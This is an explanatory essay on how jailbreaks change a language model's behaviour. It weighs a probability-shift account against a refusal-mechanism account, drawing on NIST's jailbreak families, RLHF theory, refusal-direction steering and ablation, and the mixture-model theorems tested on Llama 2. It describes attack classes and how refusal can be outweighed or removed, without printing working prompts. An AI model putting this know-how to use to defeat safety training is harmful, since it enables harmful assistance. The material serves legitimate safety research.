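# How jailbreak prompts change a language model's behaviour: shifted probabilities or bypassed refusal rules

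## Policies, refusals and jailbreaks: the background

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies that offer one to the public train it further so that it declines certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud, and it usually does. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. It changes only the text given to the model, not the network's weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a jailbreak as "a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", and gives refusal as an example of such a restriction.

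Researchers describe jailbreaks in two ways. On the probability view, the model has one learned distribution over responses, which always gave the harmful answer some chance, and the jailbreak raises that chance at the expense of refusal. On the rule view, a separate mechanism detects harm and triggers a refusal, and the jailbreak either fails to set that mechanism off or disables it. A single NIST document uses both descriptions a few lines apart, explaining one technique as "decreasing the probability of refusal responses" and a whole family of others as "evading refusal behavior". Telling the two views apart requires some technical background, starting with how a model picks a word.

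### From scores to tokens

A model reads and writes tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given a context (everything in the conversation so far, including any hidden instructions from the developer), the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, or logits, can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

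$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support agent with only four candidate tokens. Their scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. The temperature then decides how much of a chance the weaker candidates get:

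| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Clarify | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A decoding method uses the probabilities to choose each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the toy agent would look up the order on every run, and someone watching it would never learn that denial had any probability. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 denial occurs about once in fifty runs. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in *Speech and Language Processing* that a sampling model "could also generate any token, just with smaller chances".

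That is true of plain sampling, but many deployed systems trim the distribution first. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probability of every other token to zero, so a deployed system can be unable to produce a response that has positive probability under the model. The randomness comes only from the draw. Hydari and Iqbal stress that under controlled conditions the same context yields the same scores, and that a standard network does not follow random paths to compute them.

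A language model is a policy in the sense used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the context and the action is the next token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) contrasts this token-level view with a completion-level view, which treats the whole response as one action. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop and converts some of its text into tool calls, such as database lookups, file edits or refunds. The token-level view suits agents well because a tool call is a string of tokens, and one different token near its start can turn a lookup into an escalation. When an agent refuses, it does not generate the call it would otherwise have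 made.

### The probability of a whole response

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. In an invented example, a model responding to a harmful request gives probability 0.9 to "I" as the first token, then 0.8 to "can't" and 0.5 to "help". The opening "I can't help" therefore has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If the model gives 0.001 to "Here" as the first token, then 0.8 to "is" and 0.9 to "how", the compliant opening "Here is how" has probability 0.00072, or roughly one in 1,400. Nearly all of that rarity comes from the first token, since "is how" follows "Here" with probability 0.72.

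The probability of a particular text is a poor guide to how a model behaves, because it is the product of the text's token probabilities and shrinks quickly with length. A hundred-token answer in which every token had a 90% chance has a probability of about one in 38,000, yet nobody would ordinarily call that answer unlikely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a model's token probabilities are usually nonzero while its sequence probabilities can be "astronomically small". The useful comparison is therefore between the combined probability of every response a reader would call a refusal and the combined probability of every response that gives the harmful help. There are too many possible responses to add these up directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of just twenty tokens. Researchers instead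 sample many responses and count how many are of each kind, or they use the first token or two as a stand-in for the rest.

### Log-odds

Percentages are an awkward scale for measuring how hard a prompt pushes. The log-odds of an event with probability $p$ are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

with the natural logarithm. Even chances give 0, unlikely events come out negative and likely ones positive. A probability of 0.1% corresponds to −6.9. Add 5 and the log-odds are −1.9, which is about 13%. Add another 5 and they are 3.1, about 96%. A third push of the same size takes the figure to 99.97%.

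So equal pushes moved the probability by 13 percentage points, then 83, then 4. The second push had the same kind of effect as the first, though the percentages alone might suggest otherwise.

The scale also fits the softmax because, at temperature 1, raising one token's score by 5 raises that token's log-odds by exactly 5. In the toy support agent, that increase would raise the probability of denial from 1.9% to about 74%.

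A second reason to use log-odds is that independent pieces of evidence add up. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the log-odds beforehand plus a term for how strongly the evidence favours it. Two independent clues that each favour a hypothesis twentyfold add about 3 units apiece. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) models prompts this way, as evidence about which concept (a persona, for example) the output should reflect. Whether a real network adds evidence this neatly has to be measured, because two features of a prompt may overlap, or one may matter only when the other is present.

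### How training teaches refusal

Jurafsky and Martin divide training into three stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in enormous collections of text. That text contains plenty of both refusals and harmful instructions, and the training objective favours neither. Instruction tuning trains the network further on requests paired with good responses, and developers who want the model to refuse can include harmful requests paired with polite refusals. The last stage uses preferences, given as pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled accepted and the other rejected. In the textbook's example, the prompt asks how to embezzle money. The accepted response declines and notes that embezzlement is a felony, while the rejected one starts explaining how to do it.

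The best-known way to use such preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Lambert, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. If annotators prefer refusals to harmful help, this training makes refusals more probable.

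Left alone, this process can drift a long way from sensible language in pursuit of reward, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. Suppose a starting model refuses a certain request half the time and complies the other half. Training it to refuse 99% of the time raises the divergence to 0.64. The divergence is 0.685 at 99.9% refusal and 0.693 at 100%, so the penalty does little to stop training from pushing the refusal rate from 99% towards 100%.

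*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the ideal result of this procedure as a tilt of the starting policy towards high-reward responses. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If the rewards are finite, ideal training can therefore make a response much less likely but can't remove it entirely, nor can it introduce a response that started with zero probability. The formula describes only the outputs that ideal training would produce, so it doesn't prove the probability view. An actual network could compute those outputs with many small adjustments or with one compact harm detector.

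### Jailbreaks by class

NIST sorts manually written jailbreaks into two families. Competing-objectives attacks set the model's safety training against something else it learned to do, such as following instructions. The standard example is role-play, in which the request is part of a character's lines. Mismatched-generalisation attacks put a request in a form that the model can understand but that its safety training did not cover. They include rewording and unusual formats, such as encodings or less widely spoken languages.

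Other attacks do not depend on a clever writer. An optimised string is text that an automated search has found to make compliance more likely. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes such strings as unintelligible to humans, so a reader cannot tell from the wording why they work. Attacks with many in-context examples fill a long prompt with demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour, and they succeed more often with more demonstrations, according to *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026). With a prefill, someone who controls the start of the model's answer writes its first words, and the model continues from there.

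The definition excludes two related attacks. The first is retraining a model to stop refusing, which changes its weights. The second is hijacking an agent through instructions hidden in a web page. There the attacker is a third party, not the model's user, and NIST treats this separately as indirect prompt injection.

Jailbreaks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a human or automated judge counts the attacked model's response as harmful help. Judges disagree, sometimes by a lot, and the rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each sampled response has an independent 5% chance of being harmful, ten tries give about a 40% chance of at least one success, so rates for one try and for ten are hardly comparable. The success rate also hides near misses. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token,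 a prompt that makes compliance almost as likely as refusal scores zero, the same as one that leaves compliance very unlikely.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can measure how often a model refuses by examining its outputs. To study what produces the refusals, they look at activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes at each layer and token position as it turns the context into scores. The model scores each candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of the final layer's activation at the last position with a learned vector for that candidate, then adding a constant. In the toy support agent this activation has two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), while real models have thousands at each position.

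A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To build a probe for harmfulness, a researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model, records the activations at some layer, fits a weighted sum of those numbers that separates the two groups, and tests it on new prompts. High accuracy shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but this evidence is correlational and does not show that the model uses the information. If most of the harmful prompts mention chemicals and most of the harmless ones mention recipes, the probe may be detecting chemistry instead. Even if the probe does detect harmfulness, that information may play no part in the model's decision to refuse.

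A related and even simpler tool is the difference-in-means direction. Average the activations over the harmful prompts, average them over the harmless ones, and subtract:

$$d = \text{mean}(\text{activations, harmful}) - \text{mean}(\text{activations, harmless})$$

The result is a direction in activation space that points from one group towards the other. In 2024, researchers used this method to find what they called the refusal direction, and much of the case for the rule view depends on it.

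A known direction can be used to change a model's activations in two ways. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes their component along it. In the toy agent, Hydari and Iqbal give the denial token the learned vector (−1, 0), which can serve as the direction. Adding it once changes the activation from (1.0, 0.5) to (0, 0.5) and raises the probability of denial from 1.9% to 17.5%. Adding it again gives (−1.0, 0.5) and a probability of 61%. The two steps raise the log-odds of denial by similar amounts, about 2.4 and 2.0. Ablating the direction from the original activation gives the same result as the first step, (0, 0.5), because that step happened to cancel the component exactly.

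Bigelow and colleagues argue that steering in general shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, whatever the prompt. In their experiments that held only within a range. Very large steering pushed the activations outside the region where the relationship applied, and with some models steering had no clear effect at all. If a model stops refusing under heavy steering, the reason may be that its activations are badly damaged, which would stop it doing most other things too. A careful experimenter therefore checks that the rest of its behaviour is intact.

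Activation patching is a more targeted intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, uses the term for a family of methods that replace chosen activations with zeros, averages, noise or values from another run of the model. For a jailbreak the procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on a plain harmful request, which it refuses, and save the activations.
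2. Run it on the same request with the jailbreak, so that it complies.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the first.
4. Measure how much of the refusal comes back.

If copying an activation from the plain run into the jailbroken run brings back most of the refusal, that activation is enough to restore it. Copying from the jailbroken run into the plain run tests whether the original activation is necessary for refusal.

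*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that patching supports "definitive causal claims", while probing identifies only correlations. The contrast is right, but "definitive" seems too strong. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and the way of corrupting the input could lead to different results. For example, suppose the log-odds of refusal are 4 in the plain run, −3 in the jailbroken run and 1 after patching. The patch has then closed 57% of the gap measured in log-odds, but 73% measured in probability.

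Steering experiments also do not by themselves show how jailbreaks work. If adding a direction to a model's activations makes it refuse and removing the direction stops it from refusing, the direction can control refusal, but a jailbreak might still work in some other way. To show that a jailbreak works through this direction, an experimenter would have to find that the jailbreak lowers the component along the direction, and that putting the component back restores refusal while the jailbreak is still in the prompt.

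### What would count for each view

Several observations do little to settle whether a jailbreak shifts probabilities or bypasses a refusal rule. Every successful jailbreak shifts probabilities, even one that disables a rule, because the model's last step is always a softmax. Every shift in probability also has some mechanism behind it. Finding that a harmful answer had nonzero probability before the attack proves very little, since almost any string of tokens does. A sudden flip from refusal to compliance also proves little, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token and can produce a flip when a smooth change in probabilities puts a different token on top.

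If the probability view is right, repeated sampling without any attack should produce harmful answers at a measurable rate, at least for some requests, and that rate should help predict how much pressure an attack needs. The effects of separate pressures should roughly add in log-odds. Refusal should depend on many contributions spread through the network, so that removing a small part couldn't eliminate refusal without also affecting other behaviour.

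The rule view predicts that a distinct part of the model controls refusal. Removing that part should end refusal across many kinds of harmful request while leaving the model's other abilities intact. The part should be inactive during successful jailbreaks and active during failed ones, even when the prompts look alike, and reactivating it during a successful attack should restore the refusal. It should have little effect below some threshold of activation and nearly its full effect above it. The view also allows for a model whose activations still represent a request as harmful even though refusal isn't triggered, which would be hard to explain on a pure reweighting account.

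Both views could be partly right, because a network might contain a compact refusal component that works by degrees, adding two units to the log-odds of refusal for one prompt and six for another. The rule view would then be right about where refusal comes from, and the probability view about how a jailbreak overcomes it. The question therefore has two parts, whether the pressure to refuse passes through a distinct part of the network, and whether that pressure has a threshold or can be outweighed gradually.

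## The case that a jailbreak shifts probabilities within one distribution

The probability view holds that safety training makes harmful answers rarer without removing them from the model's distribution. A jailbreak then only has to supply a context in which those answers are likely again, rather than turn off a refusal rule. Supporters of the view have derived both claims mathematically. The first follows from the usual training objective. The second, that a prompt can bring harmful answers back, needs stronger assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those.

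### Training scales harmful answers down

Write $\pi_0$ for the starting policy, $r(x)$ for the reward of response $x$, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the KL penalty (called β earlier). Reinforcement learning from human feedback then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is the tilt described earlier,

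$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Rearranging the formula gives $r(x)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\lambda\log Z$, and substituting that into the objective turns it into $\lambda\log Z-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is at its best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories, so the result covers an agent's sequence of tool calls as well as a chatbot's reply.

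The size of the tilt depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the starting model complies with a harmful request half the time and refuses the other half, and every refusal scores one point more than every harmful answer. Ideal training lowers the log-odds of compliance by $1/\lambda$. The log-odds start at 0 and fall to −10 with $\lambda=0.1$, which is about a one in 22,000 chance of compliance, or to −20 with $\lambda=0.05$, which is about one in 485 million. Training reduces the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay the same. If a jailbreak only reverses this reduction, the model should give roughly the harmful answer that the starting model would have given.

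A different objective could remove those answers entirely. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, which ruins the model for most purposes. A strict yes-or-no constraint removes only the forbidden responses, by multiplying their probabilities by zero. A developer can approximate that constraint outside the model by discarding unacceptable responses and sampling again.

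Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, blame the penalty for the harmful answers that remain after training, because it pulls the model towards whatever the starting model would say, including harmful help. For harmful prompts only, they changed the penalty to pull the model towards the answers the starting model gives when the request is preceded by a reminder about ethical standards. Compared with the standard version of the same training, the average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 requests from AdvBench (both are collections of harmful requests). A helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The modest improvement fits their explanation, though the new penalty may simply have pushed the model harder towards refusal.

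Real training doesn't reach the ideal optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping the training early, so the formula is at best a rough guide to a finished model. Even ideal training would leave a gap in the argument. For a given prompt, the formula compares the policies before and after training, but explaining a jailbreak requires comparing two prompts under the same policy. If the reward were right for every prompt, ideal training would make harmful answers less likely on the jailbreak prompt too, so the formula doesn't explain why a change of wording undoes that effect.

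Su and colleagues assume that it can. They split a prompt into a concept (the harmful thing) and a query (the wording around it), and let the attacker change only the query. By assumption, the attacker can then move the model's output distribution by some distance ε towards harm. The attack succeeds once the harmful answers have a combined probability of at least $p$, at which point the attacker needs about $1/p$ tries to get one. Their theorem, headed "Jailbreak is unavoidable", puts the chance of finding such a query at no less than

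$$1-\gamma_s\,(1-\Phi(a_\varepsilon))$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $a_\varepsilon$ grows with the attacker's reach and with the number of possible harmful answers relative to safe ones. $\gamma_s$ measures how tightly training has concentrated the model in very safe territory. If $\Phi(a_\varepsilon)$ is 0.95 and $\gamma_s$ is 2, the attacker succeeds at least 90% of the time. If $\gamma_s$ is 100, the bound is −4, which guarantees nothing. Safety training aims to concentrate the model in safe territory, so the theorem does not justify the word "unavoidable".

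### A mixture of good and bad behaviour

An explanation of how wording moves the distribution comes from Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. A model learns from text by many sources, some of which behave badly, so they write its distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

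$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The model's distribution is a mixture of an ill-behaved component, $P_-$, and a well-behaved one, $P_+$, where α is the weight of $P_-$ before any prompt. Sampling from the mixture is like tossing a heavily biased coin once to choose an author, who then writes everything. Each sentence gets a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, and a model's alignment is its average score. The framework requires $P_-$ to have an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.

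A prompt $s$ changes the weights by Bayes' rule. If $w$ is the bad component's weight after the prompt, then

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w}=\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+\log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Training sets the first term on the right. The second term is the evidence from the prompt, and it is positive when the bad component was more likely to produce that text. The prompt does not change the components themselves.

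How fast the evidence accumulates depends on how different the components are. Wolf and colleagues call $P_-$ β-distinguishable from $P_+$ if, for text drawn from $P_-$ and every number of earlier sentences $n\ge 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P_-(s_{n+1}\mid s_1\ldots s_n)}{P_+(s_{n+1}\mid s_1\ldots s_n)}\right]>\beta$$

The condition requires each further sentence of bad behaviour to add more than β, on average, to the log-odds of the bad component over the good one, however many sentences came before. It would fail if the good component's predictions came to match the bad component's after a few sentences, because later sentences would then no longer shift the log-odds.

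Take $\log(1/\alpha)=20$, which makes α about two in a billion, and let each sentence contribute exactly 7:

| Sentences of bad behaviour in the prompt | Log-odds of the bad component | Its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0.0000002% |
| 1 | −13 | 0.0002% |
| 2 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 3 | +1 | 73% |
| 4 | +8 | 99.97% |

The main result, theorem 3.1, generalises this calculation. For any ε above zero, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

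$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The first term in the bracket accounts for overcoming the good component's initial advantage, and the second for reducing its remaining influence to the chosen tolerance. The log 4 is slack from the proof. With the numbers above and ε = 0.01, the length is 3.7, so four sentences are enough.

The prompt length an attacker needs depends on the logarithm of α, so making bad behaviour rarer increases it only slightly. If training made α another million times smaller, the attacker would need about two more sentences. Wolf and colleagues conclude that a process which reduces a bad behaviour without removing it cannot make a model safe against prompting. They allow that a cap on prompt length could protect a model whose α is small enough.

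The same arithmetic applies to defences that work through text. A developer's preset instructions count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to outweigh them. For instructions of length $|s_0|$, theorem 3.2 adds

$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}|s_0|+\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s_0|}{\delta}}+1$$

sentences to the guaranteed length. β′ is a ceiling on the average evidence in each sentence of the instructions, σ measures how much the evidence varies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Using ratios that Wolf and colleagues estimated for one behaviour (1.5 for β′/β and 0.35 for σ/β) and a δ of 0.1, ten sentences of instructions add about 20 to the attacker's bill. That is protection, but of a kind an attacker can buy off.

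In a conversation, the model's own refusals have a similar effect. Each refusal stays in the context as further evidence for the good component, so an attacker whose first attempt is too weak makes the next one harder. Drawing $n$ responses and keeping the best-behaved one helps much less, adding only $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences, or two-thirds of a sentence for a hundred responses in the worked example.

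### The test on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from Meta with 13 billion weights. Nobody can extract $P_-$ from a real network, so they approximated it by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few hundred statements that display the unwanted side of a behaviour. They examined agreeableness and anti-immigration views most closely. The experiment therefore concerns whether a chatbot takes on an attitude, rather than whether it gives harmful help that it normally refuses.

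They fed the chat model increasingly long passages written by the stand-in. The theory predicts that the KL divergence between the stand-in and the chat model starts near $\log(1/\alpha)$, falls by about β with each sentence, and flattens out near zero. Averaged over ten passages, the divergence fell roughly linearly for the first three sentences. The ratio of the fitted $\log(1/\alpha)$ to the fitted β was 3, so the theory predicts that the bad component takes over at around three sentences.

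They then checked the model's behaviour directly, sampling 32 responses after each sentence of each passage and labelling them by hand. The responses turned bad at about the predicted length, and an aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The responses also fell into two groups, one displaying the attitude and the other avoiding it, as expected from a mixture but not from a model whose every answer got slightly worse.

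Wolf and colleagues give a range of 18 to 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for β across behaviours. Taken literally, the bad component starts with a weight somewhere between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Sampling from the unprompted model could hardly confirm numbers that small, so they come entirely from the fit. (For actual harmful requests, other researchers have measured the chance of a harmful answer more directly.)

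The pretrained model, which had no safety training, gave a β about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer (a lower α) but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour (a higher β), so that each bad sentence in a prompt shifts the probabilities further. In a made-up example, training raises β from 1.4 to 7 and cuts α from 1.8% to two in a billion. The bad component then overtakes the good one at just under three sentences both before and after training, so training has added no protection against this kind of prompt.

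The attack's success depended on the format of the passages, even though their content was much the same, which is awkward for the account above. The researchers trained two versions of the stand-in on the same statements, laid out in different formats. The chat model resisted passages from the first version, so it could serve as $P_+$ when they estimated that β was about 20 for agreeableness. Passages from the second version did misalign the chat model, and the researchers used these to demonstrate the attack. The theory can account for this by treating format as evidence too, but a rule that fails to detect harm in an unfamiliar layout would explain it at least as well. The fivefold difference in β is also less secure than it looks, because the pretrained model was tested with the first format and the chat model with the second.

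### Where the components come from

The idea that one model contains many possible authors predates the theorems. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that to predict how a text continues, a model has to infer what kind of author wrote it. He demonstrated this on an invented encyclopedia in which each article had a single author. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets, even where the two contradicted each other.

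Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without labelling the authors. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the rest only with an O-type author. A probe on the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When he set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. A network trained only on prediction can thus learn a mixture, infer from the context which component applies, and generate text from that component. This was the easiest case, though, because Andreas had generated the training articles from a mixture.

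Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, applied the idea to jailbreaks. He describes a chatbot as a superposition of well-behaved and badly behaved characters. Each new line of text updates the characters' weights in a roughly Bayesian way. Nardo thinks a jailbreak works by supplying text that would be out of place in any story about the good character, which sharply lowers that character's weight, and not by tricking or persuading the character.

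Readers found a flaw in Nardo's further argument that a long enough conversation would end with the bad character even if nobody attacked. Nardo reasoned that the bad character can pretend to be good but the good one never behaves badly, so a single slip rules out the good character. In the readers' toy example, the good character always writes "A", the bad one writes "A" or "B" with equal probability, and both start at 50%. Every "A" doubles the odds in favour of the good character, so the chance of ever seeing a "B" approaches 50% but never exceeds it. Nardo agreed, in a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of the post, that the original argument was "sloppy".

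The correction makes the theory more precise. In an exact mixture, text that the model samples for itself can raise or lower the weight on each character, but the average change is zero. Any systematic shift must therefore come from outside the model, and in a jailbreak it comes from the user. Readers found an exception for models with short contexts. If a model sees only its last ten outputs, the odds against the bad character can never exceed about a thousand to one, so given enough time the model will slip into that character. This matters much less when the context is long.

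*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) keeps the basic picture. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's summary of the persona selection model describes this later training as promoting some of the Assistant's responses and suppressing others. Refining a character involves more than increasing its weight, however, and the two-component formula has no term for the other changes.

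Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, use a more general mixture to explain why a model's behaviour can change abruptly partway through an output. In their account of a jailbreak, the text so far is much more probable under the unsafe component than under the safe one, so the rest of the output follows the unsafe component. Their main tests used maths and reasoning problems. They cut a response short at different points, regenerated the rest, and looked for the point after which the answer was settled.

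### Are the components real?

The evidence for the mixture in real models depends heavily on the fine-tuned models that stand in for its components. Wolf and colleagues defend these stand-ins by arguing that each component corresponds to part of the training data, so a model fine-tuned on similar data should resemble it. They also report that pairs of stand-ins, one good and one bad, could separate well-behaved from ill-behaved statements, typically with over 95% accuracy, and that a classifier could do the same using the activations of ordinary Llama models.

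Both findings show that the models represent the difference between the two kinds of statement, but a model could do that without its distribution being a mixture of two authors' distributions. The stand-in also differs from the chat model in style, format and usual topics. The measured divergence includes those differences, so the fitted $\log(1/\alpha)$ may reflect how unusual the stand-in's sentences are more than how rare bad behaviour is.

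This objection weakens the behavioural result less than it weakens the fitted numbers. Passages of bad behaviour made the chat model behave badly once they reached roughly the length the fit predicted, and the responses were labelled by hand, separately from the divergence measurement. The result is still one modest success, on two attitudes and a model from 2023.

### Jailbreaks that display no bad behaviour

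The prompts in the theorem consist of text that displays bad behaviour. This describes attacks with many in-context examples reasonably well, as well as role-play with a villain as the character. It doesn't describe optimised strings or harmful requests in an unusual encoding, and many successful jailbreaks are only a line or two long.

Wolf and colleagues can answer that their prompt lengths are upper bounds and that a prompt's effect depends on its likelihood ratio. Any prompt works if $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ is much larger than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. In the worked example the ratio has to exceed about 485 million, which even a short prompt could mathematically do.

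This saves the theorem but weakens the explanation. It is easy to see why a bad author would be more likely to write bad sentences, but much harder to see why one would be hundreds of millions of times more likely to write a request in an obscure encoding. If the only evidence of a high ratio is that the attack worked, the theory redescribes the attack without explaining it.

The probability view explains encoded requests better through the tilted policy than through inference about authors. Safety training adjusts a model's responses to the prompts it covers and relies on generalisation for all others. Where the adjustment doesn't generalise, the model answers much as it would have before safety training, even if no bad component gains weight. The view can therefore explain both of NIST's families. Role-play supplies evidence for a different author, while an unfamiliar format takes the request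 outside the region where training lowered the probability of harm.

However, a supporter of the rule view would explain the second family in nearly the same words, saying that the model learned to detect harm in plain requests but its detector does not fire on encoded ones. We cannot tell from the outputs alone whether a reduction in probability failed to generalise or a detector failed to fire.

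### Could the theory fit anything?

The theorem requires much more than a positive chance of bad behaviour, as a comparison of two hypothetical models shows. Every model with a softmax has such a chance, including one with a flawless refusal rule and a tiny amount of noise.

In the first model, every sentence has a one-in-a-billion chance of being harmful, whatever came before it. In the second, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the author writes only harmful sentences, and otherwise no sentence is harmful. Both models are equally likely to produce a harmful first sentence, but the first produces two in a row with probability $10^{-18}$ and the second with probability $10^{-9}$. If the prompt contains one harmful sentence, the second model will continue with another, while the first model's chance of doing so is still one in a billion. The theorem covers only the second model, because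 the first has no component of fixed weight that keeps behaving badly.

It therefore matters whether bad behaviour in the context makes further bad behaviour more likely, and by how much. The success of attacks with many examples suggests that real models resemble the second case at least somewhat.

A deeper objection is that anyone can write any distribution as a mixture in infinitely many ways. Nardo raised this in a comment, admitting that the theory risks being "ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial" because the decomposition isn't unique. No observation could refute the theory if its supporters define new components after seeing the results. When a jailbreak produces unexpected behaviour, they can always define a component as whatever the model does in response to that prompt, then say that the prompt raised the component's weight.

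Researchers can answer this objection by fixing $P_-$ and $P_+$ first, estimating α and β from one set of prompts, and then using the theory to make predictions about other prompts that could prove false. Evidence from separate sentences should add up in log-odds. Longer preset instructions should require proportionally more text from the attacker, and a model should be harder to jailbreak in a conversation full of refusals than in a new one. The Llama 2 experiment tested one prediction of this kind, and Bigelow and colleagues have since fitted a related model of belief updating to a wider range of behaviour. Such tests lend a mixture some support only if it passes them with few adjustable parameters and doesn't need a new component for every attack.

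Even if a mixture passed all these tests, we still wouldn't know how the network implements it. Andreas describes an earlier experiment in which a network trained to predict product reviews came to encode a review's sentiment in a single unit. That unit predicted whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy, and forcing it to a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the text the network wrote. Positive and negative reviewers form a natural mixture, yet one small part of the network controlled the choice between them. A refusal mechanism could work the same way. A model with a harm detector also produces a mixture of what it writes when the detector fires and what it writes when the detector misses, so a mixture that fits the outputs well doesn't rule out a detector.

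## The case that a jailbreak bypasses a separate refusal mechanism

On the rule view, a jailbreak keeps a separate refusal mechanism from acting. The model then complies much as it does with an ordinary request, because nothing inside it has triggered a refusal. How plausible this is depends on what "rule" means.

### What "rule" could mean

A literal refusal rule would be an if–then instruction inside the network, such as "if the request concerns weapons, print a refusal." Nobody has found one in the weights. Literal rules do exist outside the model, in the separate filters that companies use to screen prompts and answers. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and these filters blocked about 2% of the requests. When a prompt gets past such a filter, that is not evidence of how the model itself refuses.

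"Rule" can also mean a written policy that the model cites when it declines. Citing a policy is weak evidence that the policy caused the refusal, since training can teach a model to write "this goes against my guidelines" as easily as any other sentence. Such citations are also uncommon. Li and colleagues classed only 6% of refusals as appealing to the model's own rules or guidelines, while 70% appealed to ethics, harm or the law. It is harder to judge whether the policy caused the refusal when a model reasons through a written policy before answering.

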